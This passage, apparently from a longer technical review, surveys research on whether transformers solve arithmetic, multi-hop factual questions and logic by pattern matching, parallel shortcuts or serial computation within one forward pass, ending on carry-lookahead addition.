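Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that models of this kind will fail on long problems. Suppose a task needs $n$ steps, each of which fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$. If errors almost never cancel out, the probability of a correct answer is about $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, the same formula that Bie and colleagues used for carries.

For a chain in which each step uses the result of the last, they allow for lucky recoveries. Let $s_n$ be the probability of being right after $n$ steps and $c$ the highest probability that a step turns a wrong value into the right one. A model is right after step $n$ only if it was right before and made no mistake, or was wrong before and got lucky, which leads to

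$$s_n\le(1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1}+c .$$

As the chain grows, this upper limit approaches $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon$ = 2% and $c$ = 0.1%, accuracy ends up below 5%.

The mathematics is sound, but, like the carry errors, it is as consistent with an algorithm whose steps sometimes fail as it is with matching. It also does not determine the size of $\varepsilon$. A model that fails on 2% of steps has an even chance of completing 34 steps without a failure, and one that fails on 0.2% has an even chance of completing about 346. The argument does not apply to models that notice and correct their mistakes, because for them $c$ is no longer small.

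GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, tested models' familiarity with school word problems by varying the names and numbers in problems from GSM8K, a popular collection. Accuracy differed between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered it by up to 65%. The researchers took these results as a sign that models copy reasoning steps from their training data. Critics objected that much of the variation between versions could be chance. A model that solves 90% of such problems will vary by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation) between sets of 100, even if it treats every version alike. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The effect of the irrelevant remarks is too large to be chance, but they affect which calculation a model chooses, and a model can choose the wrong one whatever method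 it uses to calculate.

### A precise definition of pattern matching

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, solved the problem of easy pieces by inventing tasks in which no piece is easier than another. Their simplest task has three input tokens and one output:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\big).$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ are random tables. The model sees only inputs and final outputs, never the intermediate value $f_1(x_1,x_2)$.

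A learner can still discover that two pairs have the same intermediate value. Suppose the training data contain A B P → 7 and C D P → 7, so the pairs A B and C D give the same output in the same context. If the data also contain A B Q → 4, the learner can guess that C D Q gives 4 too, without having seen it. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally *k*-equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the data and give the same output in all of them. The data's *k*-coverage is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from the training examples by swapping equivalent fragments. They define pattern matching as generalisation within this coverage, so generalising beyond it requires some other mechanism.

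We can use this definition to predict, before any test, which inputs a model could get right. Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on tasks with 50 tokens. With 5,000 examples, requiring only one shared context was enough to cover every test input whose two table entries had both occurred in training, so an ideal learner would have got all of them right. The trained models needed more shared contexts than that. With 10,000 examples, they learned inputs with many supporting contexts quickly and inputs with few of them slowly or not at all, even after 50,000 passes through the data. On inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the same as guessing.

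They also proved how much data such a learner needs. For a task with $n$ tokens, full accuracy within the tested domain requires a number of examples that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

$$N\sim n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}.$$

The exponent is 2.25 if the learner needs two shared contexts and approaches 2.5 as it needs more. The measured exponent was 2.26, and it hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. With that exponent, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by about 4.8, although the two tables have only four times as many entries. For three chained tables, the measured exponent was 2.58. It fell to 1.76 when the models learned to write out the intermediate values.

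Fragments with the same intermediate value had similar internal states in the models, and changing those states affected the answer. The models had therefore learned to find the intermediate value and then use it, although they had never been shown it. Pattern matching in this sense still involves steps, in this case two lookups in sequence, much like the chain from "6 plus 9" to "ends in 5" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

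That result depends on the structure of the task. In another task, $x_2$ influenced the output both through $f_1$ and directly through $f_2$. Two pairs with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they also share $x_2$, so the training data contain much less evidence that any two pairs are equivalent. The models failed on many test inputs even after training on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. After 36,000 passes through the training data, one model reached 96% accuracy, but it had a separate internal state for each combination of the intermediate value and $x_2$. Writing out the intermediate value helped only partly.

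Long multiplication has this difficult structure, since the 7 in 7 × 49 is used to compute both 63 and 28. But arithmetic also has regularities that random tables lack, such as 7 × 9 equalling 9 × 7 and the same multiplication table applying to every column. Chang and colleagues list both as ways to generalise beyond coverage. Their law therefore limits what matching alone can achieve, and a language model that exceeded that limit on arithmetic would have to be using something besides matching.

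### Two facts in one forward pass

Questions that combine two facts test the same structure in language models. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have found Texas first and then its capital. It might also have stored a direct link from Dallas to Austin, since the two names often occur together.

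In the graph of the model's features, those for Dallas activate those for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a stored link from Dallas to Austin could not produce. For some replacements that were not US states, the researchers had to insert the new features more strongly.

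This is again a selected success, and earlier studies of open models found a less reliable process. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer, Stevie Wonder, is the bridge entity, the answer to the first question and the subject of the second. The study tested whether mentioning him indirectly made the model recall him internally, and whether the model then used what it knew about his mother. It found substantial evidence for the first step but only moderate evidence for the second. Larger models did better at the first step but not clearly at the second.

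According to Biran and colleagues (2024), whose work is summarised in the survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it, but many failures occur because the model identifies it too late. Biran and colleagues took the internal state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and ran the model from there, which corrected some of the errors. The model evidently contained the facts it needed, but too few layers were left to look up the second one.

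Other successes involve no chain of steps. To rule these out, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in training. The best models still combined the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. Pan and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which models solved multi-step arithmetic problems written in words as if the order of the operations made no difference. The models did well when the problems had a fixed layout and failed when the statements came in a random order. This is a bag of heuristics in a fairly literal sense, since the models ignored the order of the steps in a task where it matters.

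### Exposure in training

A model's ability to chain two facts may depend on whether its training text ever chained them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in two-step statements, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. The others appeared only in the biographies.

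Without two-step statements, the models answered up to 97% of single questions correctly but about 1% of two-step questions. With them, accuracy on two-step questions rose to as much as 76% for people who appeared in such statements, including people left out of the later question-answering practice. For everyone else, it stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine versions of the experiment. Statements that named the friend had no effect on their own. Accuracy on three-step questions remained at 1% to 2% for both groups.

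Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. The 76% may overstate even this limited ability, because the two-step statements seem to have covered the same kinds of facts as the test questions, so a model could sometimes have recalled the answer without combining facts. Their claim that exposure is necessary is broader than the evidence, which comes from artificial biographies and models with at most 774 million parameters.

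Results from larger models are mixed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models that learned two invented facts through extra training failed to combine them, but could succeed if one of the facts was real. A likely explanation is that the second fact has to be stored in late enough layers. In one model examined in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity had emerged by layer 5, and the final answer became more likely only after that. If the second fact is stored in the early layers, the model processes those layers before the bridge has emerged. Training on text that combines a fact with others would favor storing it again in later layers, and real facts, unlike invented ones, usually occur in many such combinations.

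Some models fail at multi-step questions even when they don't have to recall the facts from memory. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text on passages of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last was the question. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Yet *ImplicitHop* (2026) found that three much stronger open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps when the prompt contained the facts under invented names. From memory, they got only 37% to 64% of two-step questions right, although they knew each of the facts involved. Even with the facts in the prompt, success depends on the format. When the same models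 had to name a point two links away in an artificial network, they were right only 9% to 40% of the time.

### Recent models and longer chains

Ryan Greenblatt built a test from facts that models already know, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to give the answer at once. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), he describes how he chose unrelated facts, so that stored links would rarely help, and made sure that naming the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions right. Newer models did much better, especially when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler:

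| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. The Gemini scores are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if it came with any reasoning, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the scores.

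The filler contains no information about the question. It gives the model more positions to compute at, but information still has to pass upwards through the same layers, so the longest possible chain of steps doesn't grow. The gain must come from doing more computation in parallel, perhaps by making each lookup more reliable.

In a companion test that separates parallel recall from serial steps more directly, adding a dependent step lowered accuracy far more than adding a fact. When the task is to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, the model can look up both at once. With the question repeated five times, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, with filler, fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Yet Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of single-fact questions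 correctly in the main test, including questions that asked for an element by its number. The types of facts differed slightly between the two versions, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

This limit isn't fixed. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model it was compared with, though it still fails on some. The improvement weakens the view that models can combine only what their training text has already combined, because few texts are likely to connect an age at death with a chemical element.

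### Stages in propositional logic

Studies of factual questions suggest that models carry out steps in successive layers. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) claim to have found such an order in logic problems. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for the value of C, which is true. In two-step problems, the model has to work out another value first. The researchers tested four models on problems using 11 logical rules. When the prompt gave the facts first, two Qwen3 models got about 87% of the answers right, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B about 64%.

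When Chen and colleagues replaced the activity for one part of the prompt with its average, the facts mattered most in early layers, the definition of C in middle layers and the question in late layers. Patching showed that information collected at the last token of each part. The order across layers stayed the same when the definition came before the facts, so it doesn't just follow the order of the text. The question's place in this order is less informative, because the model answers immediately after the question, where late layers would matter most in almost any transformer.

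The researchers also identified attention heads that mark the boundaries between parts, heads that collect information within a part, and heads that attend back to the truth values. In Qwen3-14B, they took 64 of the heads that attend back to the truth values and replaced each one's output with its average. The probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one fell by 0.74. Doing the same to 64 heads with none of these roles raised this difference by 0.04. The roles were much less distinct in the other two model families. In Llama, removing eight heads of any role lowered accuracy to about the same level, and in Mistral, removing even unrelated heads seriously harmed performance.

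The analysis also covers only the prompt pairs that a model solved both before and after a fact changed, about 35% to 40% of pairs for Llama and Mistral, so it can't show whether the same stages occur when the models fail.

Ordered stages are hard to reconcile with an unordered bag of rules, but they don't show that the model follows a general procedure. In "not A or not B", A and B have only four combinations of truth values, and the middle layers could store a small table for each familiar expression. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the MLPs compute at each stage. Researchers could test the model on expressions that combine familiar operators in arrangements it didn't see in training. A model that applied the operators one by one should handle these expressions if it had enough layers, while a model that stored a table for each expression should fail even on short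 ones.

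## Models trained from scratch

To test whether a model has learned a rule, researchers need problems that weren't in its training data, and nobody knows exactly what a large pretrained model was trained on. Researchers who train a small model themselves do know, because they write the training data. They can often also show that the network can represent a general solution, either by constructing one on paper or by getting the same network to learn it in another way. If the model still fails, training didn't find a solution that the network could represent. When a pretrained model fails, researchers can rarely tell whether this is the reason or whether the network couldn't represent a general solution at all.

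### Shortcuts to automata

An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and keeps track of a state. It has a finite set of states and a fixed table $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current one and the next symbol:

$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t).$$

Column addition has this form if the state is the carry and each symbol is a pair of digits. For parity, which is even simpler, the state starts at 0, flips at each 1 in the input and stays the same at each 0, so the final state is 1 only if the number of ones is odd.

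A transformer could follow an automaton by using one layer per step, but it would then need *T* layers for *T* symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied solutions that need far fewer. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than *T*, and to exclude giant lookup tables they concentrate on shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially. For the string 10110110, parity has at least two:

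| Method | Working | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One bit at a time | States 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 8 |
| Combining pairs | 1 0 1 1, then 1 0, then 1 | 3 |
| Counting | Five ones, which is odd | 1 count, 1 check |

Combining pairs takes seven operations, only slightly fewer than the serial method, but four of them happen in the first round and two in the second.

The same trick works for every automaton. Each symbol stands for a function that maps every possible state to the next one, and the network can merge two neighbouring functions into one without the starting state. For parity, "flip" followed by "flip" is "keep". The network can't combine the states themselves in pairs, because each state depends on the one before. A sequence of 100 symbols needs seven rounds of merging. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this merging for any automaton with a depth proportional to log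 *T*, where *T* is the sequence length, and an MLP width proportional to the square of the number of states.

Counting needs even less depth, because one attention head can average all the bits at once and one MLP can then work out whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues use a theorem that breaks automata down into counters and resettable memories to show that a large class of automata, called solvable, have shortcuts whose depth doesn't depend on *T*, though their width can grow exponentially with the number of states. Two layers are enough for a walker on a line with a wall at each end, however long the line is. Automata outside the solvable class probably have no constant-depth shortcut, for reasons from complexity theory.

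All these constructions are exact for sequences up to the length they are built for, so they are parallel algorithms and not heuristics.

To see whether training finds such solutions, the researchers trained GPT-2-like models with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. Each model saw at most a million of the at least 2^100 possible sequences, so it could not have memorised them all. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. More complex automata needed deeper networks. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they continued, so the best runs show what training can find but may not be typical.

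The models had at most 16 layers for 100 steps, so they can't have taken one step per layer. This limits what the experiment shows about which solutions training tends to produce, because the models could not have learned a purely serial one.

The learned shortcuts were less general than the theoretical ones. A parity model trained on strings with equal chances of 0 and 1 became less accurate when the researchers changed the proportion of ones. They suspected that the model counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd, which would make it fail on counts that were rare in training. For example, fewer than one in a thousand random strings of length 100 has more than 65 ones. Accuracy fell for unusual counts, as this explanation predicts. It also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training.

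Recurrent networks, which update a state one symbol at a time, had neither problem. A transformer that wrote out each state, with its attention biased towards recent tokens, also handled both changes. The shallow parity model therefore combines a parallel method that is correct in principle with a last step learned case by case. On familiar strings, its answers would match those of an exact algorithm.

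### Problems with the premises in order

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on chains of up to five additions and subtractions, such as "a=6+2, b=a-3, c=4+b", followed by a request for the value of c. The model has enough layers to take the steps one at a time, which Liu and colleagues' models could not do. All results are remainders on division by 23, so that every number is a single token. No test problem begins with the same two steps as a training problem, though the first step alone may match.

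When the premises always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never seen any with six or seven steps. Activation patching showed that the result of each step formed at the end of that step and moved to later layers as the next step used it. When the researchers changed the early numbers but kept an intermediate result the same, the effect disappeared after that point. The model failed completely when each token could attend only to its own step, and it regained most of its accuracy when tokens could also attend to the previous step.

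This is a serial computation inside one forward pass, learned from questions and final answers alone. It doesn't support the idea that training always avoids serial methods when it can.

The result changed when the researchers shuffled the premises in the training data. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, whichever order the test problems used. The average hides a split:

| Variables being subtracted, in five-step problems | Accuracy |
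|---|---|
| None | 90–92% |
| One | 9–20% |
| Two or more | 2–5% |

Guessing would give about 4%. Lin and colleagues infer that the model ignores the steps and chains the numbers with their signs. For the example above, 6 + 2 - 3 + 4 gives the right answer, 9. If the second premise were "b=3-a" instead, b would be -5 and c would be -1, which is 22 here, but the chain would still give 9. About a third of five-step problems contain no subtracted variable, so training often reinforces the rule.

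Chaining the numbers is a heuristic in the strict sense, but not because it runs in parallel. Subtracting a variable reverses the sign of every number that went into it, so each number's sign in the final sum depends on whether it was reversed an odd or even number of times. A shallow network can solve this parity problem exactly, but the model learned neither that solution nor the serial method.

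Lin and colleagues' comparison shows that the arrangement of the training data can determine whether a model learns step-by-step calculation or a crude rule. It does not show that a model trained on shuffled premises could have learned step-by-step calculation. Such a model must first find the premise that defines each variable, and they did not show that 12 layers are enough for both the search and the calculation. They also found the same weakness with more data and with other models.

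### Multiplication with the steps removed

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) describe a case where the better solution was clearly possible. They trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems and their answers, it got about 1% of the products right. Using 12 layers or training for much longer did not improve the result.

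The researchers then trained the same two-layer network on the same problems by a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each example included the written partial products and running sums of long multiplication. After every pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight tokens of this working, until only the question and answer remained. The trained network got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps, which showed that ordinary training had not failed because the network lacked capacity.

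The difficulty lies in the middle of the product. For each column *k*, a multiplier has to add the products of all digit pairs that belong to that column and the carry from the column to its right:

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1}.$$

The last digit of this running total is the answer's digit, and the rest is the next carry. For 47 × 68 = 3,196, the columns are:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running total | Digit written |
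|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| Tens | 4 × 8 + 7 × 6 = 74 | 5 | 79 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 6 = 24 | 7 | 31 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, a column can contain four products of single digits, and its carry depends on all the columns to its right. The ordinary model quickly learned the first digit and last two digits of the product, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits in between. It still got about 81% of all digits right, so its answers would have looked much like the partly right products that Dziri and colleagues attributed to surface patterns.

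In the successful model, each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number and stores the pair. When the model writes an answer digit, second-layer heads collect the pairs it needs from these earlier positions in the text. A stored pair is a weighted sum of two digit vectors, which identifies the digits but is not their product, so an MLP presumably multiplies them. A linear probe estimated the running total far more accurately in this model than in the ordinary one. The successful model also arranged the ten digits by parity and by remainder on division by 5, much like the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in larger models. The ordinary model showed no such pattern.

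To check their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues again trained a model without written steps, but added a second objective that required two attention heads to predict the running total. Accuracy rose to 99%. This result supports their explanation, though the extra objective is specific to multiplication and helps the model with the steps by supplying the key intermediate value.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits of a product depend on distant tokens only because the problem is written in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough to carry it out. But that model repeats a local operation, so its success is weak evidence of what a fixed stack of layers will learn from ordinary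 text.

### Why removing the steps can work

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that helps to explain why a model may need intermediate steps during training that it can do without later. The proof covers a harder version of parity, in which the answer is the parity of *k* bits out of *n* and the model has to discover which *k* bits matter.

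Earlier theory had shown that gradient-based training of limited precision can't learn this parity task from a practical number of examples when given only the answers. Finding seven of the eight relevant bits doesn't help, because their parity matches the answer only half the time, as often as a random guess. Written steps make the task learnable, because each step is the parity of just two earlier values and the model can learn it separately.

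For *k* = 8, the steps form a tree with four parities of pairs at the bottom, two parities of four bits above them, and the answer at the top. Huang and colleagues' training method starts with every step visible, then hides the steps one level at a time, from the bottom up. Each time a level is hidden, another layer of the network learns to compute it. They prove that this succeeds in log₂ *k* stages, here three, with a number of examples that grows only polynomially with *n*. Hiding the steps one at a time would take seven stages. The finished model gives the answer in a single forward pass by combining pairs, the second method in the parity table above.

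The proof covers a heavily simplified transformer with much of the solution built in. Huang and colleagues fix the MLPs in advance to compute the parity of two bits, and restrict attention so that each position can attend only to lower levels of the tree. The result is still a clear example of a parallel algorithm that a network can implement, and can learn when trained with intermediate steps but not, in practice, when trained on answers alone.

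### Deduction and surface cues

Written steps also helped models learn logic. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained models to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, such as "if A and B, then C". The depth of a problem is the number of rounds of deduction it needs. With the facts A and B and a second rule, "if C, then D", the statement D has depth 2.

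The answers to randomly generated problems of this kind can be partly predicted without solving them. In the original data, for example, a statement that occurred more often in the problem was more likely to be provable, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation to 0.08. They also trained the models to write out derivations, in a separate branch that the models could not access when answering directly.

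In eight-layer models, training on derivations raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 18.9 percentage points on problems no deeper than those in training. Removing the surface cues added 7.1 points when the models also trained on derivations. Without derivations, removing the cues had no measurable effect at these depths, so taking away the easy rule was apparently not enough to make the models learn the harder one.

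With enough layers, direct answers were nearly as accurate as written derivations, even on problems that were larger or connected differently. But the models still had to write out their steps to solve problems deeper than any in training. So a network with enough layers can learn something better than surface cues without learning a procedure that works on problems of any depth. Vompa and Tammet describe what it learns as an approximation of deduction, which could fit many solutions between a bag of heuristics and a general algorithm.

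### Parts that a model can reuse

A bag of heuristics tied to particular problems should fail when familiar pieces appear in a new combination. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) tests this with a two-layer transformer that reads a few assignments, such as "c=1, b=17, a=42", and then a sum, such as "b+19", whose answer is 36. All sums are taken modulo 59. Training left out about 30% of the possible number pairs in every form, so a model that never saw "1+3" also never saw "c+3" with c equal to 1. It also excluded certain variables from the first or second place in the sum.

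The model correctly solved 99.4% of sums with the excluded pairs and 99.6% of sums with variables in new places. Its first layer links each number to its variable, and its second layer fetches the numbers that the sum needs. One MLP then adds them, whether they came from variables or appeared directly in the sum. When the researchers fed this MLP every pair of numbers without the rest of the circuit, it added 99.94% of them correctly.

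The model first learned to add plain numbers, in roughly the first 5,000 training steps, and its ability to look up variables improved abruptly soon afterwards. It took about 15,000 steps to learn to handle the variable b in a position where it had never seen b. The neurons that add respond in waves, as they do in small networks that first memorise modular sums and much later switch to an exact algorithm. Those networks are a known counterexample to the view that training always ends in heuristics.

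Exoo and colleagues also found that the model had to be trained on about a quarter of all number pairs before it could add the others, and that sums with two variables had to be at least a fifth as common as sums with none. Their detailed analysis covers a single training run on a very small task. Still, it shows one part of a network doing the same job for different kinds of input, after earlier layers have prepared those inputs, a structure that a mere collection of votes on the answer lacks.

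Composition is harder when the model has to recall both facts from memory. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) describes earlier findings that models learn to combine facts only under demanding conditions, such as very long training on data rich in combinations. Karmim and colleagues went further and concluded that a model must be trained on two-step statements about a person before it can answer two-step questions about that person.

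A later study, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026), casts doubt on that conclusion. The researchers trained an eight-layer GPT-2-like model on facts about 200 invented entities and on two-step questions that used only 95% of the facts. At first, the model almost always failed to combine the remaining 5%, although it had learned them individually. The researchers then presented every fact a second time, with a placeholder in front that moved it to the position of the second fact in a two-step question, but added no new two-step examples. After long training, the model combined the remaining facts correctly.

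Three further experiments narrow down the cause:

- If only the remaining 5% of facts appeared in the new format, the model still failed to combine them.
- If only some of that 5% did, it succeeded only partly.
- If the training data contained no two-step questions, it failed on all of them.

The model therefore needed practice in combining facts, and a shared format that connected the facts used in that practice to the others. Venuto and Venuto conclude that the architecture was not the obstacle. The result fits the earlier explanation that the second fact must be available in late layers, since the new format may lead the model to store it there. However, the study did not trace where the facts are stored.

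### What shapes a model's numbers

Training conditions also determine whether a model develops the number circles that the Clock algorithm needs. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors with which models first represent the numbers from 0 to 999. These vectors contained strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and so did a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

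Such a pattern may not be useful. The average vector for numbers ending in 3 may differ from the average for numbers ending in 4, but individual numbers may vary so much around these averages that nothing can tell the two groups apart. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe needs the periodic pattern to read a remainder, but that the pattern alone is not enough. They then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and about 0 on an older kind of recurrent network, even though the recurrent network had the stronger pattern.

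Periodic patterns are therefore poor evidence of an algorithm by themselves, though Kantamneni and Tegmark's case for the helix doesn't rest on them alone.

To find out where the usable structure comes from, Fu and colleagues altered the training text:

| Training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each passage | 45.0 |
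| Numbers swapped between passages | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random | About 0 |

The model evidently learns about a number's last digit from the surrounding words and numbers, before anyone trains it on sums. The transformer's score fell to 72.1 with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, while another architecture did slightly better with it. Remainders on division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed close to unreadable throughout. If a later neuron responds to multiples of 13, as one does in Nikankin and colleagues' study, the model probably has to compute that property in its layers.

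The researchers also trained transformers on nothing but addition, and the tokenizer determined whether the models reliably learned remainders. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, the models learned clear representations of the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 with either optimiser. To produce each token of the answer, the model has to compute a sum and drop the thousands, so the task requires remainders. When every number and answer fitted in one token, the task did not require them, and the representation varied with the optimiser and the random starting point. One of these runs never learned to solve new sums. In base 15, the models learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

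Two networks of the same size and design can therefore learn different number representations because their tokenizers differ. An explanation based only on how much computation each solution needs would not account for this difference.

### From small models to large ones

Successes in small models are a better guide to large models than failures are. If a 12-layer network can learn to pass intermediate results from layer to layer, a larger network has the capacity to do the same. But Bai and colleagues' small models got almost no four-digit products right after ordinary training, while a fine-tuned model they cite, with 2 billion parameters, reached 95%. Pretrained models have also been trained on many worked calculations, and training on written steps led to success in the experiments on multiplication and logic. It is unknown whether pretraining has the same effect without a deliberate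 schedule for removing the steps.

Larger models also seem to use some of the crude rules. Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with about 70 billion parameters, and asked them to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, whereas a model that worked through the steps in order should do worse on the longer problems. All four models date from 2024. The researchers did not examine the models' internal workings, so the test shows only that they shared a weakness with the small model.

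Sudden changes of method may be less common in large models. Small networks have only one task to learn, and they often make these changes after training repeatedly on the same few examples. The usable number structure in Fu and colleagues' language model grew gradually, as did the heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B. Venuto and Venuto expect that in larger models the stages of a calculation may be spread over more components and harder to identify, and that their placeholder format may not work.

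The findings on number representations have the most direct support in larger models. In models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes could read a number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly, even when the number spanned several tokens. All of these models have the representations needed for exact addition on circles, though they may not use them.

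## Limits of a single forward pass, and what written-out steps change

Bai and colleagues' small model failed to learn multiplication from answers alone, although its network could carry out an exact method. For some other tasks, complexity theory suggests that no transformer can be right on every input in a single forward pass, however it is trained. If addition were one of those tasks, a bag of heuristics might be the best a model could do without writing out its steps.

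### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The width of a forward pass can grow with the input, but its depth is fixed by the network. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that this makes it no more powerful than a certain kind of shallow circuit, again meaning a wiring diagram. Each operation in the circuit can read any number of bits and check whether at least, or at most, *k* of them are 1. For the bits 110011, a check for at most three ones gives "no". The number of operations can grow at most polynomially with the input length, and the depth stays constant. The set of tasks that such circuits can perform is called TC⁰. It includes parity, because the circuits can count the ones.

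The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have at most about log *n* bits of precision for an input of *n* tokens, so doubling the input adds a constant number of bits. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable assumed infinite precision, which would let a single number store the whole input. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so the log *n* limit is much closer to practice.

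The theorem gives an upper limit on what a forward pass can do. To show that a particular task is out of reach, one must also show that it lies outside TC⁰, which rests on conjectures. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a single pass can't solve every system of linear equations, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the set of tasks an ordinary program can perform in a polynomial number of steps. Complexity theorists widely believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

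The limit also applies only to long enough inputs. For inputs of a fixed length, a shallow network can always solve the task with a giant lookup table. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a model with 80 layers must start to fail, so it can't explain an error on a three-digit sum. It concerns only what the architecture allows, not which of the possible solutions training tends to produce.

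### Adding without waiting for the carry

School addition takes one step per column. In 4567 + 5433, the units add up to 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The tens add up to 9, and the carry makes 10, which again leaves 0 and carries 1. The same happens in the hundreds and the thousands, so the answer is 10,000, and its first digit depends on a carry that started in the units.

A machine can instead look at all the columns at once and mark what each one does with carries:

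| Column | Digits | Total | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 4 + 5 | 9 | Passes a carry on |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | Passes a carry on |
| Tens | 6 + 3 | 9 | Passes a carry on |
| Units | 7 + 3 | 10 | Creates a carry |

A column with a total of 8 or less would stop a carry, but this sum has none.

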